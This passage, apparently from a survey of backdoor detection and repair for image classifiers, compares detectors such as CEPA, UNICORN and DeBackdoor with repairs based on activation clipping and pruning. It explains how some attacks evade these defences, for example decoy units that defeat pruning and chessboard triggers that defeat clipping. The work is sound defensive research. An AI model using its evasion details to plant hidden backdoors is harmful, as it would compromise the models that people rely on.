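MM-BD also has to compute gradients, so the defender needs access to the model itself, not just a service that returns its answers. An attacker who controls training can deliberately keep the target class's margin small.

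### A shared shift inside the network

CEPA, the detector that Li and colleagues designed, returns to trigger inversion but does not assume that the trigger changes every image in the same way. For a suspected source class s and target class t, it takes clean images from s and gives each image x its own change, δ_x. It then minimises the average over these images of

−log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ·‖f(x + δ_x) − f(x) − μ‖²

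Here p_t is the probability the model assigns to class t, and f(x) is the list of activations in one internal layer. The first term pushes every image into class t. The change δ_x shifts that layer's activations by f(x + δ_x) − f(x), and the second term penalises the distance of this shift from a common shift μ.

The search alternates between improving the changes δ_x with μ held fixed and setting μ to the average of the current shifts. The changes start at zero, and the search ends when the network assigns at least 90% of the images to class t and the changes have stopped shrinking. This keeps the changes small without an explicit limit on their size.

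For an ordinary pair of classes, the changes found this way should be adversarial examples specific to each image, so there is no reason to expect them to cause the same shift. For a backdoored pair, the shifts should be large and similar. CEPA combines size and similarity in the ratio σ/‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the size of the common shift and σ measures how widely the individual shifts vary around it.

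In a made-up case with three images and a single activation, shifts of 9, 10 and 11 give a μ of 10, a σ of about 0.8 and a ratio of 0.08. Shifts of −4, 1 and 6 give a μ of 1, a σ of about 4.1 and a ratio of 4.1. CEPA looks for a class whose ratio is abnormally low, using the same kind of outlier test as Neural Cleanse or MM-BD.

A backdoor may be clear at one layer and not at another, as the chessboard backdoor was, so Li and colleagues suggest testing several layers and using the most extreme result. This requires a stricter threshold, because each extra layer adds another chance of a false alarm.

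Li and colleagues also checked whether μ captures the backdoor itself. They took new test images and searched for changes to each that would produce the shift μ, without specifying the target class. The model assigned 81% to 93% of the altered images to the target class, depending on the attack, compared with 92% to 97% for the attacker's own triggers. This is good evidence that the shift carries over to new images. The evidence for CEPA as a detector is much weaker than for MM-BD, because they tested it on only four backdoored networks and one clean one, too few to establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

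### UNICORN and the case against it

UNICORN handles different embedding functions by changing the space in which it searches. Wang, Mei and colleagues keep the patch formula but apply it to a re-encoded image:

x′ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·u)

P is a neural network that translates the image into another representation, and Q is a second network that translates it back. UNICORN trains both during the search, along with the mask and the pattern, because a warp or a colour filter, which no patch can imitate in pixels, may be equivalent to a patch in the right representation.

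A search this flexible could find a way to make the model assign images to almost any class, even without a backdoor, so UNICORN restricts it. Q must nearly undo P, the altered image must look similar to the original, and the mask may cover at most about 10% of the new representation. Finally, UNICORN combines the small group of activations that respond to the trigger with the remaining activations from a different image. The model must still choose the target class, as it would if a real trigger were overriding the ordinary features. When the researchers removed this last restriction on one type of network, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94.3% to 64.6%.

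The triggers UNICORN recovered worked on 95.6% of new images on average, across nine types of network and eight attacks. On the WaNet model, its trigger worked on 99.95% of images, compared with 61.9% for Neural Cleanse's. These figures show that UNICORN can recover very different triggers, but they are not enough to give a detection rate, which also depends on how well the search succeeds for classes without a backdoor.

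Among their objections to UNICORN, Li and colleagues say it is unclear what data it uses to train P and Q, and that it would not be a post-training defence if it used the original training set. Wang, Mei and colleagues do specify the data. By default they assume ten clean images per class, as CEPA does. Li and colleagues also object to the limit on the mask's size, but that limit applies to the new representation, and UNICORN recovered blended pictures and colour filters that cover the whole image.

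Their objection about computation is stronger. UNICORN trains two networks for every class and assumes that the trigger works on images from all other classes. To cover one-to-one attacks, it would have to train two networks for every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 pairs for ten classes. CEPA would also have to check each pair to catch such attacks, but it trains no extra networks.

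### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Unlike MM-BD, DeBackdoor guesses the trigger, but from a broad list. The defender writes a template for each known family, such as patches, blends, filters and warps, and the detector searches within each template for a trigger that works. Popovic and colleagues assume that the defender has a few clean images and can run the model, but cannot see its weights or compute gradients. DeBackdoor can therefore be used on a model that a vendor ships as a sealed program.

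The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes small changes to it, such as moving a patch or recolouring one of its pixels. It keeps a change if the trigger works better. It also keeps some changes that make the trigger worse, often at first and rarely later, so that it does not settle too early on a mediocre trigger.

Attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because a slightly better trigger may not change the predicted class of any image. DeBackdoor therefore measures how far the target class's probability is above or below those of the other classes on each image, and averages a smoothed version of these differences. The standard rule flags a model if the search finds a trigger with a score above 95%.

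On WaNet and on LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each image, every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one on all three datasets. Detection was weakest for patches on handwritten digits. Some of those patches measured 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, large enough to redraw the digit, so the search found "triggers" for clean models too. Whenever the search gave the wrong target class for a backdoored model, that class was "8", which other digits are easily turned into.

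These results on thousands of models are strong, but the tests mostly gave DeBackdoor a suitable template. For WaNet, it searched over the same kind of warping grid that the attack uses. Popovic and colleagues compare their detector to antivirus software and accept that it may miss a new kind of trigger until someone adds a template, although it detected two newer attacks with the ordinary patch template. DeBackdoor is still not a universal defence in the sense used here, but it has the advantage of needing little access to the model.

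Other recent work tries to detect backdoors without data. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes the defender has only the suspect model, and lists MM-BD, FreeEagle, BARBIE and DF-MREL as recent detectors that also avoid real inputs. FreeEagle creates artificial internal activations for each class and looks for anomalies in how the rest of the network responds. An older method, DQ, checks only the statistics of the last layer's weights.

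*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) changes the objective that an existing detector optimises and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Such a change can make faint signs of a backdoor easier to detect, but the method still depends on the original detector's assumptions about which signs to look for.

Some new detectors still assume a particular kind of trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines CLIP models, which match pictures with text, after an outside company has adapted them to a customer's task. It requires the weights, about 1,000 unlabelled images that need not resemble the task's own data, and a list of possible target classes. For each class, it searches for a trigger that changes no pixel by more than a fixed amount, and it flags any class whose result is an outlier. This limit suits faint additive patterns, but a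 solid patch would exceed it because it can turn a black pixel white.

Guessing the trigger still has practical advantages. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise a multi-year programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which teams competed to detect backdoors. They write that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Analysing the weights for anomalies was faster, but it worked best on small models and with reference models for comparison.

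### When many classes are targets

Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and CEPA all look for one class that differs from the rest, so they need most classes to be free of backdoors. But an attacker can plant several backdoors with different targets, and in an all-to-all attack, every class is the target for images from some other class.

Wang, Yao and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse worked on handwritten digits when up to 3 of the 10 classes were targets. On traffic signs, its outlier test became unreliable with more than 8 target classes out of 43. The search for triggers still found a smaller patch for every target class than for any ordinary class, but there were so many small patches that none stood out as an outlier. The researchers suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered patches by eye.

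MM-BD also has trouble with multiple target classes. It removes only the largest margin before fitting the null distribution, so a second target class's margin stays in the fit and makes large margins look normal. In an all-to-all attack, every margin used for the fit comes from a target class, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the test then has no valid basis. MM-BD also cannot test a classifier with only two classes, because only one margin would remain for fitting the null distribution. According to Li and colleagues, CEPA can handle several target classes as long as there are far fewer targets than classes.

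Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models with all-to-all backdoors and compared their margins with those of ten clean models. A fixed cut-off still separated the two groups almost perfectly. But to choose that cut-off, a defender needs clean models or other knowledge of what margins are normal for the task, and MM-BD assumes that no clean models are available.

DeBackdoor checks whether any trigger scores above a fixed cut-off, rather than comparing classes. For all-to-all attacks, it searches with images from one source class at a time. Popovic and colleagues again report that it perfectly separates clean and backdoored models for WaNet and LIRA, but this result doesn't determine where to set the cut-off either. With all-to-all LIRA backdoors, the triggers it found scored an average of 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% on traffic signs, compared with 15.8% and 10.2% for clean models.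 Despite this gap, the standard cut-off of 95% would miss many of the backdoored models.

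## How does activation clipping disable a backdoor?

A defender can repair a model even when a detector gives no clear result. Activation clipping caps the outputs of units inside the network, so a trigger can no longer drive them to abnormally high values. The defender needs a few clean images but does not need to know the trigger, the target class or even whether there was an attack.

### A ceiling for each unit

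Suppose a unit has activation a for some input. Clipping replaces it with

min(a, z)

where z is the unit's bound. With a bound of 2, an activation of 1.3 stays at 1.3 and an activation of 10 becomes 2. The next layer receives the clipped values and computes its own activations from them, which the defender can clip in turn. No weight changes, so removing the bounds brings the backdoor back.

Most units in an image classifier belong to convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters, a small set of weights, at every position in the image, and the activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map. All units in a feature map respond to the same feature in different places, so their activations should have the same range and they can share one bound. A layer with 64 filters needs only 64 bounds, few enough to estimate from a small set of clean images.

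Wang, Miller and Kesidis argue that clipping flattens the steep rise in the target class's logit on which a small additive trigger depends. Once a unit reaches its bound, a stronger input no longer changes its output, so the unit adds nothing more to that rise. If the bounds leave the logits of ordinary images almost unchanged, the true class keeps its score while the target class gains less. Clipping may therefore limit the target's logit enough for the true class to win, but the argument does not guarantee this for any particular set of bounds.

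### One strong response or many weak ones

An invented example shows when clipping works. On a clean image, the true class scores 4.5 and the target class scores 1. The trigger changes only the target's score, through one unit that feeds into it with a weight of 0.8. Without clipping, the trigger raises the unit's activation from 1 to 10, so the target's score rises by 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, to 8.2, and the attack succeeds. If the activation is clipped at 2, it can rise only from 1 to 2, so the target scores 1.8 and the attack fails.

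Suppose the trigger acts through ten such units, each with a weight of 0.8, and raises each activation only from 1.5 to 2.1. Together they add 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8 to the target's score, raising it from 1 to 5.8. A bound of 2 reduces each rise from 0.6 to 0.5, which gives the target a score of 1 + 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 5.0. This is more than 4.5, so the attack still works.

A bound of 1.9 would stop this attack, because the target would score only 4.2. But if the same units also reach 2 on ordinary images, this bound removes useful information too. And if a hundred units each rise from 1.5 to 1.56, the target again scores 5.8 and a bound of 2 has no effect. The chessboard trigger appears to work through such small rises in many units.

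### MM-BM: the lowest bounds that keep the clean logits

MM-BM, the repair method that Wang, Xiang and colleagues published together with the MM-BD detector, looks for the lowest bounds that leave the model's behaviour on clean images intact. Write g_c(x) for the original logit of class c on a clean image x, ḡ_c(x) for the same logit after clipping, and z_l for the list of bounds in layer l. MM-BM minimises

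average of [ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x)]² + λ·Σ ‖z_l‖

The average is over all clean images and all classes, and ‖z_l‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared bounds in layer l. The first term keeps the logits on clean images close to their original values, and the second lowers the bounds.

The bounds start far above normal activations, for example at 100, so at first they clip nothing and only the second term affects them. They fall until they start clipping the activations of clean images, which changes the logits and raises the first term. After each step, the algorithm measures the clipped model's accuracy on the clean set. If the accuracy is at least 95%, it multiplies λ by a fixed factor to push the bounds down harder. Otherwise, it divides λ by the same factor.

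In the first term, Wang, Xiang and colleagues compare the model's outputs with the original logits rather than the correct labels, because training on labels could raise the correct class's logit further and overfit the bounds to a handful of images. This choice assumes that the backdoor hardly affects the logits of clean images.

In tests on the ten CIFAR-10 attacks from the detection experiments, MM-BM used 20 clean images per class and bounded activations in only three convolutional layers, the first, fifth and ninth. The average attack success rate fell from above 90% to between 1.8% and 12.2% for the eight attacks that used a patch, a blend or a single altered pixel, but stayed above 99% for the two chessboard attacks.

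MM-BM also worked on some models that the MM-BD detector performs poorly on. In the clean-label attack with a poisoning rate of 1.5%, clipping cut the average ASR from 65.1% to 1.7%. Ten models with all-to-all backdoors also had an average ASR of 1.7% after clipping. MM-BM never compares one class with another, so the number of target classes doesn't affect it.

Clipping worked less consistently on other datasets. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, it reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets patch to 1.3%. On German traffic signs, the rate was still 26.8% for the single-pixel trigger and 78.2% for the chessboard trigger.

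*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a 2024 survey of repair methods, criticises the penalty on the bounds for not accounting for differences in the typical size of activations between layers. For example, a bound of 5 may be tight in one layer and far above any activation in another. According to the survey, these differences are likely to affect both the bounds and the best choice of λ.

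### MMAC: the lowest margins

A high bound does harm only if it lets a class reach an abnormal margin. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the penalty on the bounds with a penalty on the margins themselves. Their method, MMAC, minimises

average of [ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x)]² + λ·average of [ḡ_c(x_c) − max_{k≠c} ḡ_k(x_c)]

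The first term is the same as in MM-BM. In the second, x_c is an artificial input that maximizes the margin of class c in the clipped model. The average covers every class and many such inputs per class, because the goal is to lower all high margins, not only the highest.

The algorithm first holds the bounds fixed and searches for inputs with large margins, as MM-BD does. It then adjusts the bounds to reduce the margins on those inputs while changing the clean logits as little as possible. After several adjustments, the old inputs no longer have the largest margins, so it generates new ones and repeats both steps. It adjusts λ according to accuracy on the clean set, as in MM-BM.

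In principle, this should help when the trigger acts through many units. MM-BM penalises each bound for its size, so its penalty is no stronger for the ten units in the example above. MMAC's penalty depends on those units' combined contribution to the target's margin. However, MMAC repeatedly searches for large margins, which increases the time per model from about 25 seconds to 274.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 models with all-to-one backdoors. The models were ResNet-18s, a common 18-layer design, and the defender had 50 clean images per class. The table gives averages over the models, with the standard deviation of the ASR after the ± sign.

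| Attack | ASR before repair | ASR after MM-BM | ASR after MMAC | Recovered accuracy, MM-BM | Recovered accuracy, MMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8 ± 25.6% | 26.2 ± 36.5% | 14.2% | 52.1% |
| BadNets | 99.4% | 1.5 ± 0.9% | 2.2 ± 1.8% | 86.5% | 83.6% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5 ± 1.7% | 4.0 ± 2.5% | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| WaNet | 96.3% | 9.9 ± 11.3% | 4.2 ± 2.3% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
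| Input-aware | 94.3% | 1.6 ± 1.2% | 1.7 ± 1.0% | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| Clean-label | 94.1% | 1.8 ± 0.9% | 1.7 ± 1.0% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

On the five attacks other than the chessboard, models clipped with MMAC correctly classified 82% to 86% of triggered images and 86% to 89% of clean ones, so the trigger had lost most of its effect. But MM-BM did about as well on four of these five attacks, and slightly better on BadNets and the blended patch. The new penalty clearly helped only on WaNet and the chessboard.

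The chessboard results also varied widely between models. The mean ASR was 26.2%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. Since an ASR cannot be negative, clipping must have stopped the backdoor in some models and left it largely working in others. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot check which outcome they got.

The result also depended on how many source classes the attacker used. In sets of five CIFAR-10 models, MMAC left an attack success rate of 58.0% on one-to-one chessboard backdoors but 2.4% on all-to-all ones. With a blended patch, the rates were 16.4% and 6.7%. For BadNets backdoors, the rate was below 4% in both settings.

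On other datasets, chessboard backdoors were again the hardest to disable. After MMAC, their ASR was still 26.6% on CIFAR-100 and 19.1% on traffic signs, with a spread of more than 20 points on both. The ASR of a BadNets patch fell to 4.0% or less on these two datasets and on TinyImageNet. The clean sets in these tests contained only five images per class.

### UNIT: as tight as accuracy allows

The simplest way to choose bounds is to measure each unit's activations on clean images and cap them all at the same number of standard deviations above the mean. Cheng and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 model with a DFST backdoor. In the DFST attack, a neural network repaints the image so that it looks sunlit, and extra training discourages the classifier from relying on simple details of the trigger.

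The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% before clipping. A cut-off at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean reduced it to 20%, with clean accuracy at 90%. Lowering the cut-off to 1.5 standard deviations reduced the ASR to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. No single cut-off in the test gave both a low ASR and good accuracy, because a cut-off low enough for the units that respond to the trigger is too low for others. UNIT, which Cheng and colleagues designed to set a separate bound for each unit, also reached an ASR of 4.0%, with a clean accuracy of 91.6%.

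UNIT starts each bound at the mean plus four standard deviations. It then minimises

cross-entropy + α·(sum of all bounds)

Cross-entropy is a standard training loss that is low when the model gives the correct labels high probabilities. UNIT's cross-entropy term therefore uses labels, which MM-BM and MMAC avoid. To reduce the risk of overfitting, UNIT fits the bounds on four-fifths of the clean images and measures accuracy on the rest.

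The defender sets a limit on how much accuracy can be lost, 2 percentage points by default. After each step, UNIT measures the loss on the images it has set aside. If the loss is within the limit, UNIT doubles α and tightens the bounds further. Otherwise, it halves α and lets the bounds loosen. UNIT runs 50 steps in about 20 seconds and keeps the tightest bounds that stayed within the limit.

Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT on CIFAR-10 models with fourteen different backdoors, using 5% of the training images as the clean set. The average ASR fell from 98.4% to 3.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. The highest remaining ASRs were 15.0% for Adap-Blend and 6.6% for Reflection, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass.

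None of the fourteen attacks uses the chessboard trigger, which is the most likely to defeat clipping. Cheng and colleagues also report only ASR and clean accuracy, not recovered accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues found that capping an activation worked better than deleting it. They kept UNIT's bounds but set any activation above its bound to zero. Over six attacks, the average attack success rate was 15.2% with zeroing and 5.6% with clipping, and zeroing also gave slightly lower clean accuracy. If a unit also helps with ordinary classification, zeroing it discards its normal signal, while clipping removes only the excess.

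How well clipping worked against the same six attacks depended on which layers were bounded. Bounding only the first two layers cut the ASR to 3.2% for BadNets but left it between 75% and 79% for Reflection, DFST, Adap-Blend and an Instagram-style colour filter. Bounding only the last two layers brought it below 8% for Reflection and the filter but left it at 34.8% for DFST and 57.8% for Adap-Blend. Good results on these two required bounds on all layers. MM-BM bounds three layers, which may be too few for such attacks, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues did not test it on them.

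UNIT did worse against NARCISSUS and COMBAT, two newer clean-label attacks. It still outperformed five other recent repairs, but Cheng and colleagues concede that it falls short against these attacks. They suspect that triggered and clean images produce activations too similar for UNIT's bounds to separate.

### How many clean images are enough?

A fair comparison between UNIT and MMAC has to take account of the clean set. Five percent of CIFAR-10's training set is 2,500 images, five times as many as MMAC had. Cheng and colleagues repeated their test with smaller clean sets:

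| Clean images for UNIT | Average ASR | ASR on Adap-Blend | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.0% | 18.4% | 91.9% |
| 2,500 | 3.2% | 15.0% | 91.8% |
| 500 | 5.9% | 47.6% | 89.4% |
| 50 | 8.4% | 58.6% | 87.6% |

When UNIT used 500 images, as MMAC did, it left an attack success rate of about 2% on BadNets, blended, input-aware and clean-label backdoors, and 9.9% on WaNet. MMAC left between 1.7% and 4.2% on its versions of these five attacks. Much of UNIT's apparent advantage therefore disappears when both methods use the same number of images, though the results don't show which method is better because the networks and some of the triggers differed.

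Fifty clean images, five per class, were enough to disable most of the fourteen backdoors, which makes clipping attractive to a defender with almost no data. The average result is misleading for the harder attacks, though, because Adap-Blend still works more than half the time when the clean set is small. Fewer images give a less accurate estimate of how high each unit's activation normally goes, and a bound that is slightly too loose matters most when the trigger barely pushes activations above the normal range.

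*PAD-FT*, a 2024 repair method, selects its own clean subset to learn the bounds because a separate clean set is often unavailable. If that subset includes triggered images, the bounds may adapt to the high activations they are supposed to remove.

### The price for a model without a backdoor

Clipping does not require detecting a backdoor first, so a cautious user could apply it to every downloaded model. Most of those models presumably have no backdoor, so losing accuracy on clean models matters at least as much as losing it on backdoored ones.

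| Dataset | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MM-BM | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MMAC | 91.4% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | UNIT | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | MMAC | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | UNIT | 74.8% | 73.1% |
| TinyImageNet | MMAC | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | MMAC | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs | UNIT | 97.1% | 95.2% |

These losses, which the MMAC and UNIT papers both describe as small, look larger when measured as an increase in errors. On CIFAR-10, MMAC raises the error rate by nearly half, from 8.6% to 12.5%, and UNIT raises it from 4.9% to 7.8%. On traffic signs, MMAC nearly doubles the error rate. Users with good reason to suspect a backdoor may accept the extra errors, but they are a serious drawback in a routine precaution.

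UNIT's budget gives the defender approximate control over the accuracy loss. The CIFAR-10 model in the table lost 2.8 points under a budget of 2. With 2,500 clean images, UNIT measures accuracy on only 500 of them, so an error of a point is not surprising.

A small budget may be the better choice anyway. Cheng and colleagues varied the budget on a model with a Trojan backdoor, whose trigger the attacker designs to excite chosen units strongly. With a budget of 0.01 points, the model lost 0.65 points of accuracy and the ASR fell from 100% to 4.0%. Larger budgets added little protection for this backdoor. The default budget reduced the ASR to 2.2% and accuracy by 2.4 points, while a budget of 10 points reduced the ASR to 1.1% and accuracy by 10.5 points. Stopping a trigger that raises activations only slightly would probably require tighter bounds.

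Clipping hardly slows the model down. Classifying 10,000 images took 2.79 seconds without UNIT's bounds and 2.86 seconds with them.

### Other activation functions and architectures

An upper bound is enough for a ReLU, whose output never goes below zero. A LeakyReLU outputs a fraction of each negative input, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that a BadNets trigger made activations both abnormally high and abnormally low. They added a lower bound for each feature map and learned both bounds with the MMAC objective. On a single CIFAR-10 model, the ASR fell from 99.98% to 4.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.2%.

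Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT with ReLU and seven other activation functions, again on BadNets backdoors. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1.6% for six of the eight functions, but only to 5.3% for sigmoid and 6.0% for tanh. These two functions never exceed 1, which leaves less excess to clip. Models using them still had an ASR above 99% before clipping, so a backdoor can work without unbounded activations.

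UNIT also worked on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from them using attention layers. With bounds on every attention layer, the ASR of a BadNets trigger fell from 100% to 5.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points. This suggests that clipping is not limited to convolutional networks, but the result comes from one model and one of the easiest triggers to clip.

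All these results date from 2022 to 2024, and the evidence for each method comes from the researchers who designed it. Later work has mostly extended the idea to other kinds of network. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adds upper and lower limits to networks whose units communicate in pulses, and again uses a small clean dataset to choose the limits. Narrowing the permitted range filters out more of the backdoor but also more of the normal signal. For language models, *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) fixes suspicious internal features at values taken from a reference model. This requires a set of suspicious inputs and a related model, and the defender considered here has neither.

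MMAC assumes that a backdoor gives its target class an excessive margin, but a newer attack casts doubt on this. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10 whose target class had a maximum margin of 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96. MM-BD gave the model a p-value of 0.99 and so did not detect the backdoor. MMAC might still weaken such a backdoor because it penalises the margins of all classes, but the result concerns detection and does not establish whether clipping would stop the attack.

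### Clipping against ordinary overfitting

If clipping works by limiting overfitting, it should also help models that nobody has attacked. Wang, Miller and Kesidis tested this on networks trained on unbalanced data. Such networks often misclassify the rare classes.

MMAC's objective is unsuitable here because its first term preserves the logits on clean images, which are the ones that need correcting. When the researchers applied it to the CIFAR-10 network with a hundredfold imbalance, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.6%. They therefore replaced the first term with cross-entropy on correctly labelled images and kept the penalty on large margins. This version, MMOM, raised accuracy to 81.0% using 50 clean images per class. When half the classes were common and half were rare, with the same hundredfold ratio between them, it raised accuracy from 67.9% to 77.4%.

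Most of the improvement came from rare classes, while accuracy on the common ones fell moderately. MMOM also raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8% in the network that had trained for too long on the unbalanced data. In networks trained normally on balanced data, it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 93.2% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.6% to 69.4% on CIFAR-100.

Clipping cannot add features that the network never learned. In one CIFAR-100 test, the rare classes had only five training images each, and the network's accuracy on most of them was zero. MMOM could not raise accuracy on these classes and lowered it on the common ones, so overall accuracy fell from 39.2% to 37.1%.

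These results support the view that excessive activations contribute to ordinary overfitting as well as to backdoors. They provide less support for the margin penalty. In a test of different values of λ, MMOM reached 80.1% accuracy without the penalty and at most 80.8% with it, so nearly all the gain over the original 73.4% came from fitting the bounds to correct labels. Wang, Miller and Kesidis note that the penalty does shift accuracy from the most common class to the rarest.

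A defender who suspects overfitting but does not know its cause must choose between the two objectives. MMAC preserves the clean logits on the assumption that they are sound, while MMOM changes them on the assumption that they are biased. The researchers suggest applying both repairs in parallel but leave this to future work.

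## How do pruning and fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Pruning and fine-tuning change the network's weights, whereas activation clipping leaves them unchanged and only limits the units' outputs. Pruning deletes units by setting their weights to zero, while fine-tuning continues the network's training on clean images in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger. With either method, a defender who does not have the trigger needs another way to decide what to delete or change, and that decision usually relies on an assumption about how the backdoor works.

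### Deleting idle units

Gu and colleagues noticed that inputs containing the trigger activate units that stay inactive on clean inputs. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses this observation to repair a backdoored network. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer, and deletes units one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops once accuracy on the clean images has dropped by more than a set amount, which was 4% in the experiments.

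Pruning first removes units that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. It then removes units that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls sharply. After that, it removes units that the network needs for clean inputs. Pruning cut the ASR from 99% to 0% on a face-recognition network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and from 77% to 13% on a network that recognises spoken digits.

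An attacker can defeat pruning by making the same units process both clean and triggered inputs. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains a clean network, deletes its idle units, trains the backdoor into the remaining units, and then restores the idle units as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys first and leaves the backdoor intact. On the speech network, pruning now had to reduce accuracy by 55%, up from 4%, to give the same protection. On the face network, accuracy was below 23% by the time the attack success rate fell.

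Pruning works poorly when the backdoor and ordinary recognition share a unit, because it must either keep or delete the whole unit. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on ordinary pictures of dogs, which helps the network recognise them, and an activation of 10 on triggered images. Deleting the unit removes the activation that helps recognise dogs, while keeping it leaves the activation of 10 on triggered images. Clipping the activation at 2 would preserve the response to dogs and reduce the response to the trigger, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that clipping activations worked better than zeroing them.

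Fine-tuning on clean images has the opposite weakness. It changes a unit's weights only if some of those images activate the unit, so it leaves units that respond only to the trigger unchanged. Fine-Pruning therefore prunes first, which should remove a backdoor kept in separate units, and then fine-tunes, which can change a backdoor hidden in units that also respond to clean images.

On the speech network, pruning and fine-tuning together left an ASR of 2.0% for the ordinary attack and 0% for the attack with decoys, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Fine-tuning alone left 43.5% and 52.0%. These last two figures do not fit the explanation, under which fine-tuning should work better when the units are shared. It did on the traffic-sign network, where it left 92.1% for the ordinary attack and 41.9% for the one with decoys.

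Fine-Pruning works less well when the trigger covers the whole image. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) ran it with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rate afterwards was 5.3% for BadNets but 65.4% for a blended trigger, and clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points on average. The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the amount of clean data. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied Fine-Pruning to models without a backdoor, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and 0.3 points with all of it.

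### Deleting fragile units

Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for units that are easy to disturb. They scaled each unit's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit. In most of these errors, the network assigned the image to the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a small change can activate a unit that normally responds only to the trigger.

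ANP gives each unit a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and searches for the masks that minimise

α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

Here L is the loss on clean images, w the weights and b the biases. The disturbances δ and ξ cannot exceed a set limit, 0.4 by default. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance. All masks start at 1. In each step, the algorithm finds a harmful disturbance and then adjusts the masks to reduce its effect. At the end it deletes every unit whose mask is below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning.

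Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) fits one mask per unit, and a ResNet-18 has only 4,810 units compared with 11 million weights, so a small clean set is enough. With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4.0% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average.

These results depend on settings that the defender can't check. When Wu and Wang kept the budget at 0.4 but computed the disturbance in ten steps instead of one, the ASR of the blended attack rose from 0.5% to 31.3%, because too many harmless units looked fragile. They suggest tuning the method on a known attack and reusing the settings. Xu and colleagues point out that BackdoorBench uses the ASR to pick ANP's threshold, which a real defender can't do because they can't measure the ASR. With a threshold rule that did not use the ASR, the accuracy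 lost on a model without a backdoor rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

ANP also assumes that the backdoor sits in a fairly small group of fragile units. This assumption failed in *When the World Lies* (2026), which attacks networks that predict the results of actions for a planner. There, ANP weakened the backdoor only when it deleted at least 80% of the units it could prune, which severely reduced accuracy.

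Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for sensitive channels without using any images. A channel consists of a filter and its feature map, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. A channel that responds strongly to a small trigger must have a high Lipschitz constant.

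The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. It is the product of the spectral norms of all earlier layers and that of the channel's own weights, where the spectral norm is the most that a set of weights can stretch its input. Channels in the same layer share the earlier factors, so it is enough to compare their own norms, σ_k. Channel Lipschitz pruning deletes channel k if

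σ_k > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer, and the defender chooses u. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, it would delete every channel with a norm above 1.6.

In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, most of the channels that reacted unusually strongly to the trigger had abnormally high bounds. Zheng and colleagues report that the method disabled various attacks with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. But the bound concerns the worst possible input, so a high value doesn't prove that a channel detects a trigger. The method also works only if the trigger acts strongly through a few channels. The chessboard trigger seems to work through small changes in many units, so it should be as hard to counter with this method as with clipping.

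### Pruning masks with an inverse

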